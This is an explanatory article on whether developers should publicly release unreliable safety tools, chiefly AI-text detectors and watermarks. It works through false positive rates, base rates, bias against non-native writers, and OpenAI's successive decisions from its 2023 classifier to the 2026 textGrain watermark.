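# Should developers publicly release safety tools they know to be unreliable?

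## Safety tools, error rates and kinds of release

A safety tool is software meant to detect or reduce a harm. Examples include detectors that estimate whether AI made a text, image or recording, filters that screen messages for abuse, audit tools that probe AI models for faults, and risk scores that some courts consult about defendants. Developers sometimes publish such a tool while stating that it often errs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a free detector in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), called it "not fully reliable", and withdrew it within six months.

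Defenders of release argue that it brings feedback, openness and outside testing. Critics reply that institutions will act on the tool's mistakes despite any warning that comes with it. Others favour limited access, meaning release only to chosen users such as researchers or journalists. Much of the dispute is about how many wrongful actions a given error rate would lead to, and how far a developer can reverse a release.

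### Reliability for a purpose

A tool is reliable or unreliable only for a particular use. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, uses an international definition under which a reliable item performs as required, over a given period and under given conditions. Users' requirements depend on what they plan to do with the tool's output. A moderator with ten thousand reported posts may want only a sensible order in which to read them. *Safety for Everyone*, the nonprofit ROOST's overview of its open-source safety software, describes a review console for this kind of sorting, where a mistaken flag wastes some of a reviewer's time. In a misconduct hearing, the same mistake can lead to a student losing a degree.

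Researchers also use detectors to estimate totals. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses them to estimate how much of the web AI has written. An analyst who knows a detector's error rates can correct a total for those errors without knowing which pages the detector got wrong.

A developer knows that a tool is unreliable when it knows that the tool's error rates are too high for some likely use. This knowledge is usually incomplete. OpenAI measured its 2023 detector on a "challenge set" of English texts and published the resulting rates. It also warned that the tool did much worse in other languages and was very unreliable on texts below 1,000 characters, but the announcement gave no rates for either case, so a teacher checking a short essay in Spanish could not tell from it how often the tool would be wrong. NIST asks for accuracy figures from test sets that represent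 the conditions of expected use, which are hard to produce for a tool that anyone may use for any purpose.

### Error rates and the base rate

Two rates describe a detector's performance on material whose origin is already known. The true positive rate (TPR), also called sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the tool flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. Researchers can measure the FPR on text written before capable language models existed, because any flag on it is a false positive. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* does this with web pages from before 2022. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) does it with essays from before ChatGPT, and reports very low FPRs for the strictest labels of two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. The researchers could not estimate how many AI-written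 essays the detectors missed, because they did not know which applicants had used AI.

Someone looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. That chance is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on the TPR, the FPR and the base rate, which is the share of real cases among everything the tool checks. With b for the base rate:

PPV = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

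OpenAI's detector flagged 26% of AI-written text (its TPR) and 9% of human-written text (its FPR). Suppose a university runs 1,000 essays through it, 100 of them written by AI. The tool flags 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the 900 human ones. Of those 107 flags, 26 are right, or about 24%, so a lecturer who took every flag as proof would be wrong about three times in four. Of the 893 unflagged essays, 819 are human-written, or about 92%, compared with 90% of all the essays. A lecturer who treats a clean result as proof of human authorship has false assurance, which is unwarranted confidence that something is safe or genuine because a tool raised no flag.

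If AI wrote half of the essays, the results look very different:

| Among 1,000 essays | AI wrote 100 | AI wrote 500 |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays that the tool flags | 26 | 130 |
| Human essays that the tool flags | 81 | 45 |
| Chance that a flag is right (PPV) | 24% | 74% |
| AI essays that the tool misses | 74 | 370 |
| Human essays that the tool leaves alone | 819 | 455 |
| Chance that an unflagged essay is human | 92% | 55% |

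The tool is the same in both columns. At these error rates, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when AI has written more than about 26% of the essays. Even at the lower base rate, the tool could still help a reader choose which essays to read first. A reader with time for 107 essays would find about 11 AI-written ones by choosing at random, and 26 by reading the flagged essays.

The base rate affects even a much better detector. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a hypothetical one with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Its flags are right 95% of the time if half the essays come from AI, but only about 16% of the time if 1% do. The problem has been familiar in medicine for decades. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) repeats an example from Germany's public health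 institute, in which the PPV of a rapid coronavirus test rises from 2% to about 82% as the share of infected people rises from 0.05% to 10%.

People find this reasoning difficult, including those who rely on tests at work. Hefter and colleagues gave eight such problems to 30 physicians and 56 students, with the rates stated as percentages. Between 65% and 93% of the participants answered wrongly, depending on the problem. The physicians did not score significantly higher than the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence. People often mistake the TPR for the PPV. Earlier research found that people do better with counts out of a whole number, as in the table above, though many still answer wrongly.

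People can similarly mistake a detector's "98% AI-generated" for the probability that AI wrote the essay. As Schnell points out, the figure may be a rescaled model score or an estimate of how many sentences resemble AI writing, and even a genuine probability would depend on the base rate that the developer assumed.

The FPR is partly a choice, because most detectors flag a text when its score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more misses. *Who Writes What* (2025) gives rates for several open-source detectors on RAID, a standard collection of test texts. One of them, GLTR, wrongly flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95. OpenAI's public tool had an FPR of 9% even though OpenAI had set its threshold to keep false positives low. That setting probably helps explain why the tool caught so little AI-written text.

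### Where the errors fall

An average FPR is a fair guide to each writer's risk only if the errors are spread evenly. Suppose one tenth of the human writers face an FPR of 45% and everyone else faces 5%. The average is again 9%, and the tool still flags 81 of 900 human essays, but half of those flags are for essays by that one tenth of writers.

Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language test. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, and 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector. The detectors relied in part on how predictable the wording was, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words.

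Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, shows why better engineering may not remove such a gap. The paper uses total variation distance, which is 0 when two sources produce statistically identical texts and 1 when their texts never overlap. A detector's flag rates for two sources cannot differ by more than this distance, so a group's FPR is at least the detector's TPR minus the distance between the group's writing and AI output. If the distance is 0.3, a detector that catches 80% of AI texts must wrongly flag at least half of what the group writes. If a university capped every student's FPR at 1%, and the student closest to AI output was at a distance of 0.05, the detector could catch at most 6% of AI texts.

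The bound holds only for detectors that see a single finished text, so checking drafts or earlier work by the same student could avoid it. Nobody has measured the distances for real student groups, and Garland presents the numerical examples as illustrations. Some evidence also suggests that a gap is avoidable in some settings. Schnell cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test, reported near-perfect separation and found no sign of a penalty for non-native writers. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors in their standard settings on the same set of academic manuscripts, which non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT, and the FPR ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector.

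A tool can also perform well on ordinary material but fail when people try to evade it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on the abstracts of research papers. Neither detector flagged any original abstract from 2013 to 2015. When a language model rewrote those abstracts, Pangram missed 19.4% of the rewrites and GPTZero missed 44.2%. The researchers then ran the rewrites through a "humanizer", a program that alters AI text to escape detection, and the miss rates rose to 98.5% and 96.0%. They used only one humanizer and tested published abstracts, so the exact figures may not carry over to student essays. Still, the results show that a detector with an FPR of zero can miss nearly all AI text that has been altered to evade it. Wider access to a detector makes evasion easier, since a writer can revise a text until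 it passes.

These failings call for different remedies. Users can allow for an evenly spread error if they know its size. Errors that fall on one group stay hidden until someone measures the false positive rate for each group. Testing a tool on material from people who aren't trying to defeat it cannot show how well it will work against people who are.

### From flags to wrongful actions

A false positive harms nobody until someone acts on it. That someone is usually the deploying institution: the university, court, employer or company that uses a tool someone else developed. The expected number of wrongful actions is

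N × (1 − b) × FPR × r

where N is the number of items that the institution checks, b is the base rate, and r is the share of flags on which the institution acts without other evidence. The first two factors give the number of innocent items, and the FPR turns that into a number of false flags. The formula applies r to false flags and correct ones alike, because an institution with no other evidence cannot tell them apart.

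If a university checked 10,000 essays, a tenth of them written by AI, OpenAI's detector would wrongly flag 810 of the 9,000 human essays. The university would wrong 810 writers if it acted on every flag, but about 40 if it acted on one flag in twenty without looking further. With a detector whose false positive rate was 1%, acting on every flag would wrong 90 writers. A less accurate detector can therefore do less of this harm than a more accurate one if its users act on fewer flags.

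The developer can measure the FPR, at least for the kinds of material in its tests. The base rate depends on the population each institution checks, and r depends on the institution's rules, workload and trust in the tool. A warning label is an indirect attempt to lower r. The developer does influence N, because a free public tool will probably be used to check more texts than one available to only a few researchers.

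N counts items, and one person may submit many. At an FPR of 1% per essay, a student who hands in twenty honest essays would have about an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent, which they probably are not. Where errors depend on a person's style, fewer students are falsely accused, but the same ones are accused repeatedly. The formula also leaves out the N × b × (1 − TPR) missed cases and any harm from false assurance about them.

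### Steps of release

Release is a matter of degree. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) distinguishes five levels at which a developer can expose a detector to outsiders. The last involves a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output.

| Step | What outsiders get | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Nothing, or only the news that the tool exists | There is nothing to reverse, and release remains possible |
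| Chosen testers | Queries to a tool on the developer's own servers | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Published design | A description of the tool, without its weights | No, but outsiders must train a version of their own |
| Open queries | Results for anyone who submits material | Yes, by shutting the service |
| Published weights | The working tool, to run, copy and alter | No |

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a similar scale for systems that generate text and images. It includes staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually while studying the effects. Some products fall between rows of the table. For example, the catalogue *awesome-safety-tools* lists Google's Content Safety API, which looks for sexual and abusive images, as a free service that requires registration.

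Whether a release can be reversed depends on who runs the software. While the tool stays on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off one user or all of them. OpenAI shut down its text detector for everyone in July 2023. Solaiman notes that Meta took down a public demonstration of its language model Galactica within three days, after outsiders pointed out its risks. Closing a service stops new flags but does not undo decisions that institutions have already made. Access for chosen testers also becomes hard to reverse if the developer sends them copies, because it cannot monitor where the copies go. Stability AI planned to offer hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

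An older OpenAI detector shows how long published weights can remain available. In 2019 OpenAI released the weights of a model that recognised about 95% of the texts from its language model GPT-2. OpenAI said the detector was not accurate enough to use on its own and that publishing it would help adversaries evade detection, but it wanted to support research. The licence lets anyone copy and alter the model. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts it as *RoBERTa Base OpenAI Detector*. The page now carries a strong warning against using it on suspected ChatGPT text to make serious allegations of misconduct against students. Microsoft also offers the detector in its model catalogue, as *roberta-base-openai-detector*. In a 2026 test by Park and colleagues, the detector wrongly flagged 93.1% of the human-written manuscripts.

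## OpenAI's text classifier and the decisions that followed it

OpenAI has tried nearly every option between withholding a detector and publishing its weights. It published the weights of its GPT-2 detector in 2019. In January 2023 it opened a new text classifier to everyone, then closed it in July. Since then it has given selected testers an image classifier, withheld a text watermark, and opened a tool for checking images and audio to the public. OpenAI explained most of these decisions in writing, so outsiders can compare what it knew each time with what it did.

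### The release in January 2023

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, here human-written and AI-written text. To build this one, OpenAI collected texts it believed people had written and divided each into a prompt and a response. Language models from OpenAI and other organisations then wrote their own responses to the same prompts. OpenAI trained the classifier on the resulting pairs, in which the topic was the same and only the writer differed, using the text itself as the only input.

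OpenAI thought that good classifiers could help against misinformation campaigns, academic cheating and chatbots posing as people. It released this one "to get feedback on whether imperfect tools like this one are useful", and asked teachers, administrators, parents and students to send comments through a form. Apart from the classifier's weakness on short texts and in languages other than English, OpenAI listed these limits in the announcement:

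- The classifier sometimes labelled human writing as AI-written with high confidence.
- It was unreliable on computer code.
- It could not judge very predictable text. A list of the first 1,000 prime numbers is the same whoever writes it.
- People could edit AI-written text to evade it.
- On texts very unlike its training material, it was sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer.

The warnings about confidence mattered most for people who might act on a result. A cautious lecturer might pursue only the strongest flags, but those could also be wrong, especially for a student whose writing was unusual.

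OpenAI advised people not to use the classifier as "a primary decision-making tool" and to combine it with other ways of finding out where a text came from. It did not say in the announcement how much weight to give a flag relative to that other evidence. A lecturer with a suspicious essay and no drafts to look at might have no other evidence.

### The withdrawal, and what OpenAI learned

On 20 July 2023, 170 days after the release, OpenAI shut down the classifier and added a note to the announcement, citing the tool's "low rate of accuracy". OpenAI had published the error rates when it released the tool, so low accuracy alone cannot explain why it released the tool in January but withdrew it in July, unless the tool did even worse on users' texts than in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI gave no new measurements with the note.

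OpenAI gave a fuller account in *How OpenAI is building disclosure into every DALL·E image* (2024), a case study it wrote for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on synthetic media. The case study is mainly about images but includes a short history of the text classifier. Many groups, including educators, had asked OpenAI how to detect AI-written text. Other detectors were already available, but their makers had not clearly stated how poorly they performed on short texts, lightly edited texts and languages other than English. OpenAI wanted to offer a tool that was imperfect but came with an explanation of its limits.

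OpenAI said it withdrew the classifier because of feedback about its low accuracy and "concerns about reliance on the tool to make consequential decisions" despite its stated limitations. It inferred that users may ignore the limits of such tools and end up with false confidence or wrong conclusions.

OpenAI could not have measured this reliance in a laboratory, because it depends on how institutions act on a flag once they have the tool. OpenAI had foreseen the danger and warned against it, but by July it seems to have changed its view of how much the warning would achieve.

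OpenAI published little evidence for that change. It did not say how many institutions had relied on the classifier, and it described no cases. "Concerns about reliance" could refer to decisions that OpenAI knew of or to decisions that it feared. The release was supposed to show whether people found the tool useful, but OpenAI did not report in the note or the case study whether anyone had, or what people had written on the feedback forms.

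OpenAI might have learned as much about how people relied on the classifier from a smaller trial. It could have given the classifier to a few universities, asked staff to record what they did after each flag, and counted how often they accused a student without other evidence. This would have put fewer students at risk. It would not have met the public demand for a detector or given people an alternative to the tools already in circulation. But OpenAI could have informed the public by publishing the error rates and the list of limits without releasing the classifier, and it kept both on its website after taking the classifier down.

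### An image classifier for chosen testers

OpenAI next built a detector for images from DALL·E 3, its image generator. In the case study, OpenAI compared three ways to tell where an image came from. Metadata, which is information attached to the file, is easy to add and anyone with suitable software can read it, but a screenshot removes it. OpenAI thought determined people could also evade the watermarks then available. A classifier could still work after someone cropped or resized the image, but outsiders could use it only if OpenAI let them.

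OpenAI chose the classifier and announced it in October 2023. In early internal tests, it was more than 99% accurate at telling whether DALL·E had made an unmodified image, and more than 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping and compression. OpenAI still thought it best to limit access, because the tool was new and it did not want to promise too much. It wrote that it would move cautiously until the benefits of a method were "significantly greater than the risk of over-confidence". It said that how it would recognise that point was an open question, and only that such methods would at least have to become harder to evade.

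In May 2024 OpenAI invited research laboratories and research-oriented journalism nonprofits to apply for access to its classifier for detecting DALL·E 3 images. According to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the classifier caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than about 0.5% of images that AI had not made. It also flagged about 5 to 10% of images from other companies' generators. Those flags are mistakes if the user wants to know whether DALL·E 3 made an image, but correct if the user only wants to know whether AI made it. Even for that second purpose, the classifier would miss about 90 to 95% of the images from other generators.

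The image classifier was far better than the 2023 text classifier, but OpenAI gave it to far fewer people. The text classifier flagged AI-written text about three times as often as human text, while the image classifier flagged DALL·E 3 images nearly 200 times as often as images not made by AI. OpenAI still wanted feedback, and asked testers to study how well the image classifier worked and what problems arose when people used it. In a research project, a false flag can be recorded as an error without anyone accusing the photographer of using AI.

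### The text watermark that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had also been working on a text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that a matching detector can find. In August 2024 the company said its method was "highly accurate" and could handle local changes such as paraphrasing, but that it was still deciding whether to use it.

OpenAI's main technical objection to watermarking was that users could evade it. A user could translate the text, have another model reword it, or ask ChatGPT to insert a special character between words and then delete those characters. The last method probably works because such watermarks usually tie each word to the text just before it, which changes when the characters are deleted.

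OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise the use of AI as a writing aid by people who write English as a second language. This harm would come from correct flags. A student might use ChatGPT only to tidy the grammar of an honest essay, and a reader might treat the watermark as proof of cheating. The false flags that Liang and colleagues found are a different problem. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that a watermark detector looks for a secret key and ignores style.

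A third objection was that even a low false positive rate would produce many false flags across a large volume of text. OpenAI said that cryptographically signed metadata, by contrast, has no false positives. It added that it had put images and audio first because they were widely considered riskier.

The Wall Street Journal reported a commercial reason as well. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*, which summarises the newspaper's report, almost 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed by the company said they would use the service less if OpenAI watermarked its text. Internal documents described the method as "99.9% effective", but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors were misses and how many were false flags.

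OpenAI did not mention the survey in its August update. Its stated objections to the watermark are serious, but OpenAI had released its classifier in January 2023 knowing that people could evade it by editing text. Unlike the classifier, which changed nothing for ChatGPT users, a watermark would have marked their text and given some of them a reason to switch to a competitor. Outsiders cannot tell how much this commercial concern and the stated objections each influenced OpenAI.

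### A public tool for images and audio

On 19 May 2026 OpenAI previewed a web page where anyone can check an image for two signals that OpenAI puts into its own images (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). One is Content Credentials, signed metadata in an industry format that records where a file came from. The other is SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. The metadata carries more detail, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. On 31 July OpenAI extended the tool to audio, which carries only the watermark, and gave software developers a way to run the same checks from their own programs.

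The 2023 classifier was meant to detect text written by any AI system. The 2026 tool checks only whether a file contains a signal from OpenAI. If it finds none, the result is inconclusive, because the image may come from another company's generator or an older OpenAI model, or someone may have removed the signals. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Content provenance*, tells them not to treat a result of "not_detected" as proof that a person made the file, and to include human review where the stakes are high. OpenAI also forbids repeated queries meant to help someone remove a watermark, and limits how many checks each customer can run.

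The new tool never reports that an image is genuine. OpenAI has thus put the most important caution into the result itself, whereas the 2023 classifier's limits were listed on the surrounding page, where users could overlook them. Users of the new tool may still conclude that an image is genuine when no signal appears.

OpenAI published error rates with the text classifier and the 2024 image classifier, but there are none in the new tool's announcement or the developers' guide. OpenAI wrote that the new tool builds on what it learned from the image classifier, but didn't say what it had learned.

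### Text in the European Union

In October 2026 OpenAI began to watermark text after all. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), the company presented this as a response to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to make AI-generated text identifiable by machine. It also called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The watermark, textGrain, applies to text that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex write for users in the EU. Business customers using OpenAI's API can switch it on anywhere.

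Xiang Li, first author of the textGrain technical report, explained the method with a simplified example in a Chinese newspaper interview (Fan Xiaoli, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The weather today is very…" and gives "warm" and "cold" equal chances. Half of the possible secret keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all the keys, the two words remain equally likely. Once OpenAI fixes a key, however, the text tends to use the words that key makes more likely, and a detector with the same key can count how often it does.

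Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. In a text with 20 such choices, watermarked writing would follow the key about 14 times and unmarked writing about 10 times, but unmarked writing would reach 14 or more by luck in about 6% of cases. With 100 choices, watermarked writing would follow the key about 70 times, and unmarked writing would match that by luck in less than one in 10,000 cases. Short texts offer few choices, as do mathematics and computer code, where often only one continuation is correct.

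A watermark that biases the model's word choices more strongly would be easier to detect but would leave the model less freedom. The Gumbel-max watermark, an earlier method by Scott Aaronson, tends to produce identical answers to identical prompts. OpenAI designed textGrain to keep the answers varied, and *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) finds that this makes the watermark harder to detect.

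OpenAI's figures assume a false positive rate of 1%. For writing on psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and 200 tokens make about 150 English words. In a test on 400-token texts that Fan describes, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

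Detection rates also vary by language. OpenAI's help page *Provenance signals in content processed by OpenAI tools* (2026) gives results for all 24 official EU languages, based on translations of the same 500 prompts. The detector found the watermark in 69.0% of the Spanish texts but only 42.2% of the Romanian ones. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark in the languages where detection fell below 60%, which improved the results.

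OpenAI does not offer this detector to the public, citing "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", as Rijo reports. It accepts applications only from research, academic and similar institutions that study how well such detection works or how people understand the results. OpenAI also plans to release the textGrain technology as open source, which would let other companies watermark their own text but not detect OpenAI's watermark without OpenAI's key.

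Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson, who co-wrote the 2023 announcement and has since left OpenAI, welcomed the law but was "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools.

### Whether the decisions follow a rule

| Date | Tool | Real cases caught | Innocent cases flagged | Who could run the detector |
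|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Text classifier | 26% | 9% | Everyone, until July 2023 |
| May 2024 | DALL·E 3 image classifier | About 98% | Under 0.5% of non-AI images | Chosen testers |
| August 2024 | Text watermark | No rate given | "Low", no rate given | No outsiders |
| May 2026 | Verification tool for images, with audio from July | No rate given | No rate given | Everyone |
| October 2026 | textGrain text watermark | 42.2% to 69.0%, depending on language, before strengthening | 1% | Approved researchers |

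Everyone could use the text classifier, which had the worst published error rates in the table, while only chosen testers could use the image classifier, which had the best, so accuracy does not explain who got access. These decisions make more sense if OpenAI changed its policy in July 2023. Every later detector that handled text at all, or that inferred an image's origin from its appearance, either went to selected users or stayed inside the company. The only tool OpenAI has since opened to everyone looks for signals that the company planted in images and audio.

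A planted signal is evidently not enough for OpenAI to release a detector publicly, because textGrain has one too. OpenAI says it worries that the text detector will miss watermarks and raise false flags. It could reduce the false flags by requiring stronger evidence before reporting a watermark, though the detector would then miss more of them. It could also decline to draw any conclusion when the detector found nothing, as it already does for images. A public text detector that worked this way would catch few edited texts, but its positive results would be more trustworthy than those of the 2023 classifier. OpenAI has not explained why it ruled this out. One plausible reason is that a text detector could lead people to accuse individual writers, even when ChatGPT had only corrected their spelling.

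OpenAI gives the AI Act as its reason for watermarking ChatGPT's text in the EU, and it has not made watermarking the default elsewhere. Its main technical objection from 2024 remains, since it still says in 2026 that translation and heavy rewriting can defeat a text watermark. The law also weakens the reported commercial objection. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have agreed to the same EU rules, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, so a European user who dislikes watermarks has less to gain by switching.

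OpenAI's principle that the benefits should clearly exceed the risk of over-confidence is compatible with all its decisions about access since 2023. It would also be compatible with many other decisions, because OpenAI has never said how it measures the benefits or the risk. Outsiders could check its decisions against a rule that set an error rate, or an amount of observed misuse, at which OpenAI would open or close access to a tool.

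OpenAI has become more specific about how its detection tools may be used than about the principle behind those limits. In 2023 it let everyone use its text classifier and asked them not to rely on it too heavily, whereas in 2026 it decides in advance which uses to allow. Under the rules on its help page, a university can apply for the text detector to study how reliable the detector is, but not to check students' essays.

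## The case for release: feedback, outside testing and worse alternatives

OpenAI decides who may examine its text-watermark detector and for what purpose. Defenders of public release think a developer should not have that power over a tool whose mistakes affect other people. They argue that a tool's unreliability is a reason to publish it, because outsiders can find out how large its errors are and where they occur only if they can run it. Outsiders can also test it on material the developer did not think to collect. Teachers, editors and moderators who want a detector will use one whether or not the most careful developer offers theirs, so withholding a weak but honestly described tool may leave them with worse ones.

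### Reports from users

Developers' own tests can make a tool look more reliable than it is. In the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that recognises AI-manipulated video, the winning models caught a little over 82% of fakes that resembled their training data. On a new dataset with different content, the best models caught only about 65%. Partnership on AI's *Manipulated Media Detection Requires More Than Tools* cites this drop as evidence that such models fail to generalise.

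A public release would bring in more varied material than any contest. But in this case new test videos were enough to expose the weakness, without any newsroom having to rely on the models first.

Users are also badly placed to count errors, because they seldom know the right answer. A lecturer who sees a flag usually has no separate record of who wrote the essay. Complaints from wrongly flagged students can show that false positives happen, but not how often. They reveal few of the misses, because students whose AI-written essays pass have every reason to keep quiet. The comments OpenAI received on its 2023 classifier might have shown what users noticed, but the company never published them.

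### Seven detectors and 91 essays

Researchers who already know where each text came from can count errors accurately. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) did this in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, which reports the experiment that Schnell recounts. They tested seven publicly available detectors on the 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The average false positive rate was about 61% for the TOEFL essays and about 5% for the American ones. The seven detectors unanimously flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays.

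To check whether predictable wording was the cause, the researchers measured each essay's perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns the wording a high probability. The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the other TOEFL essays. The researchers then asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the average share flagged as AI-written fell from 61% to about 12%. When they asked it to simplify the American essays, the share rose from 5% to about 57%.

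Liang and colleagues called this a pilot study and acknowledged its small samples. The two groups of writers also differed in age, country and subject matter, so their command of English may not explain the whole gap. Still, access to the detectors made the test possible. It needed only 179 human essays, and any of the developers could have run it. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detectors tested included the one OpenAI had released for GPT-2.

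### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

The 61% figure describes the detectors of early 2023. The best commercial detectors now very rarely flag human writing that no AI has edited. In the University of Chicago working paper *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of these detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and a free one that uses the open-source language model RoBERTa. They gathered 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each.

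Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human-written novel excerpts and résumés, which averaged roughly 800 to 1,000 words, and fewer than 1% of the short reviews. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1% of the longer texts and under 3% of the reviews. The free detector wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre.

These rates favor the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas set the threshold for each detector and genre at the point that best separated the human and AI passages they were testing. They also tried the same thresholds across all detectors and genres. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram had no false positives, while the false positive rate was 0.7% for GPTZero and 95% for the free detector.

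Other researchers have found similarly low rates for Pangram and GPTZero. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested both detectors on 200 human-written texts from the RAID collection. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ran a newer version, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of its older web pages.

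A test with no false positives does not prove that the false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false positives among n independent texts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. By this reasoning, the last column of the table gives the highest rate that is still plausible for Pangram after each result.

| Test | Human texts | Pangram's false positives | GPTZero's false positives | Highest plausible rate for Pangram |
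|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | 1,992 passages | 0 | 0.7% | 0.15% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts | 0 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 2 | Not tested | 0.03% |

Most of this test material was already public, and Pangram's developers draw their training data from a pool of about 28 million human-written documents in freely available datasets (Emi and Spero, 2024, *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*). If some of the test passages were in that pool, Pangram would probably do better on them than on new writing.

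Admissions essays offer a cleaner check because applicants send them privately to a university, which makes the low false positive rates in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* more convincing. The researchers also found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

The gap that Liang and colleagues found in 2023 is not inevitable. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested three kinds of detector on Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. Non-native writers' essays had higher perplexity than those of Czech schoolchildren, apparently because grammatical mistakes make words less predictable. The same measure gave results comparable to the original ones on the English essays from the 2023 study, which suggests that the difference lies in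 the language.

Detectors still often miss AI text when someone tries to avoid detection. Epoch AI found that the three commercial detectors caught nearly all text that an AI model wrote from a simple request. When the model imitated an author's style from five sample passages, Pangram missed 10% of the results, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Each detector missed about a quarter or more of the imitations of scientific writing.

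Results with humanizers vary even more. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all longer AI passages after the humanizer StealthGPT had rewritten them, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. Karr and colleagues ran abstracts through a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, and a later version of Pangram missed nearly all of them. A detector's accuracy against one humanizer is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy against another.

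### Text that AI has lightly edited

The low false positive rates apply to text that people wrote without AI. Many people now ask a chatbot to tidy their drafts, and detectors often flag the results as AI-written. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five language models polish 300 human texts to varying degrees, then ran twelve detectors on the polished versions. After "extremely minor" edits by Llama 2 7B, a small and fairly old model, Pangram flagged about 43% of the texts and GPTZero about 65%.

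The risk of being flagged depended heavily on which model did the polishing. Across all degrees of polishing, the detectors together flagged 46% of texts polished by Llama 2 and 23% of those polished by DeepSeek-V3, a newer and larger model. Two students who made equally modest use of AI could therefore face different risks of accusation. The amount of editing sometimes mattered less. One detector, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged about 10% of texts whether the model was asked to change 1% of the words or 75%.

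More recent tests have not removed the concern. Karr and colleagues asked an AI model to improve the prose of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and make it sound more human, so the model could change more than the grammar. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the revised versions, and GPTZero flagged 38% of them. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) also reports that detectors were significantly less accurate on lightly polished Arabic articles.

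Whether such flags are errors depends on the rules the writer had to follow. If a university bans all use of AI, a flag on an essay polished with AI is correct. If it allows help with language, the same flag may lead to an accusation against a student who followed the rules. Separating human from AI text more accurately will not solve this problem, because the polished essay contains both. A more useful detector would have to estimate how much the AI contributed.

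### Where the improvement came from

Defenders of release can point to how developers responded to the 2023 study. GPTZero replied in October of that year, calling the bias "an outdated narrative", and updated its model. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* says that Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, reported a significant gap only on texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

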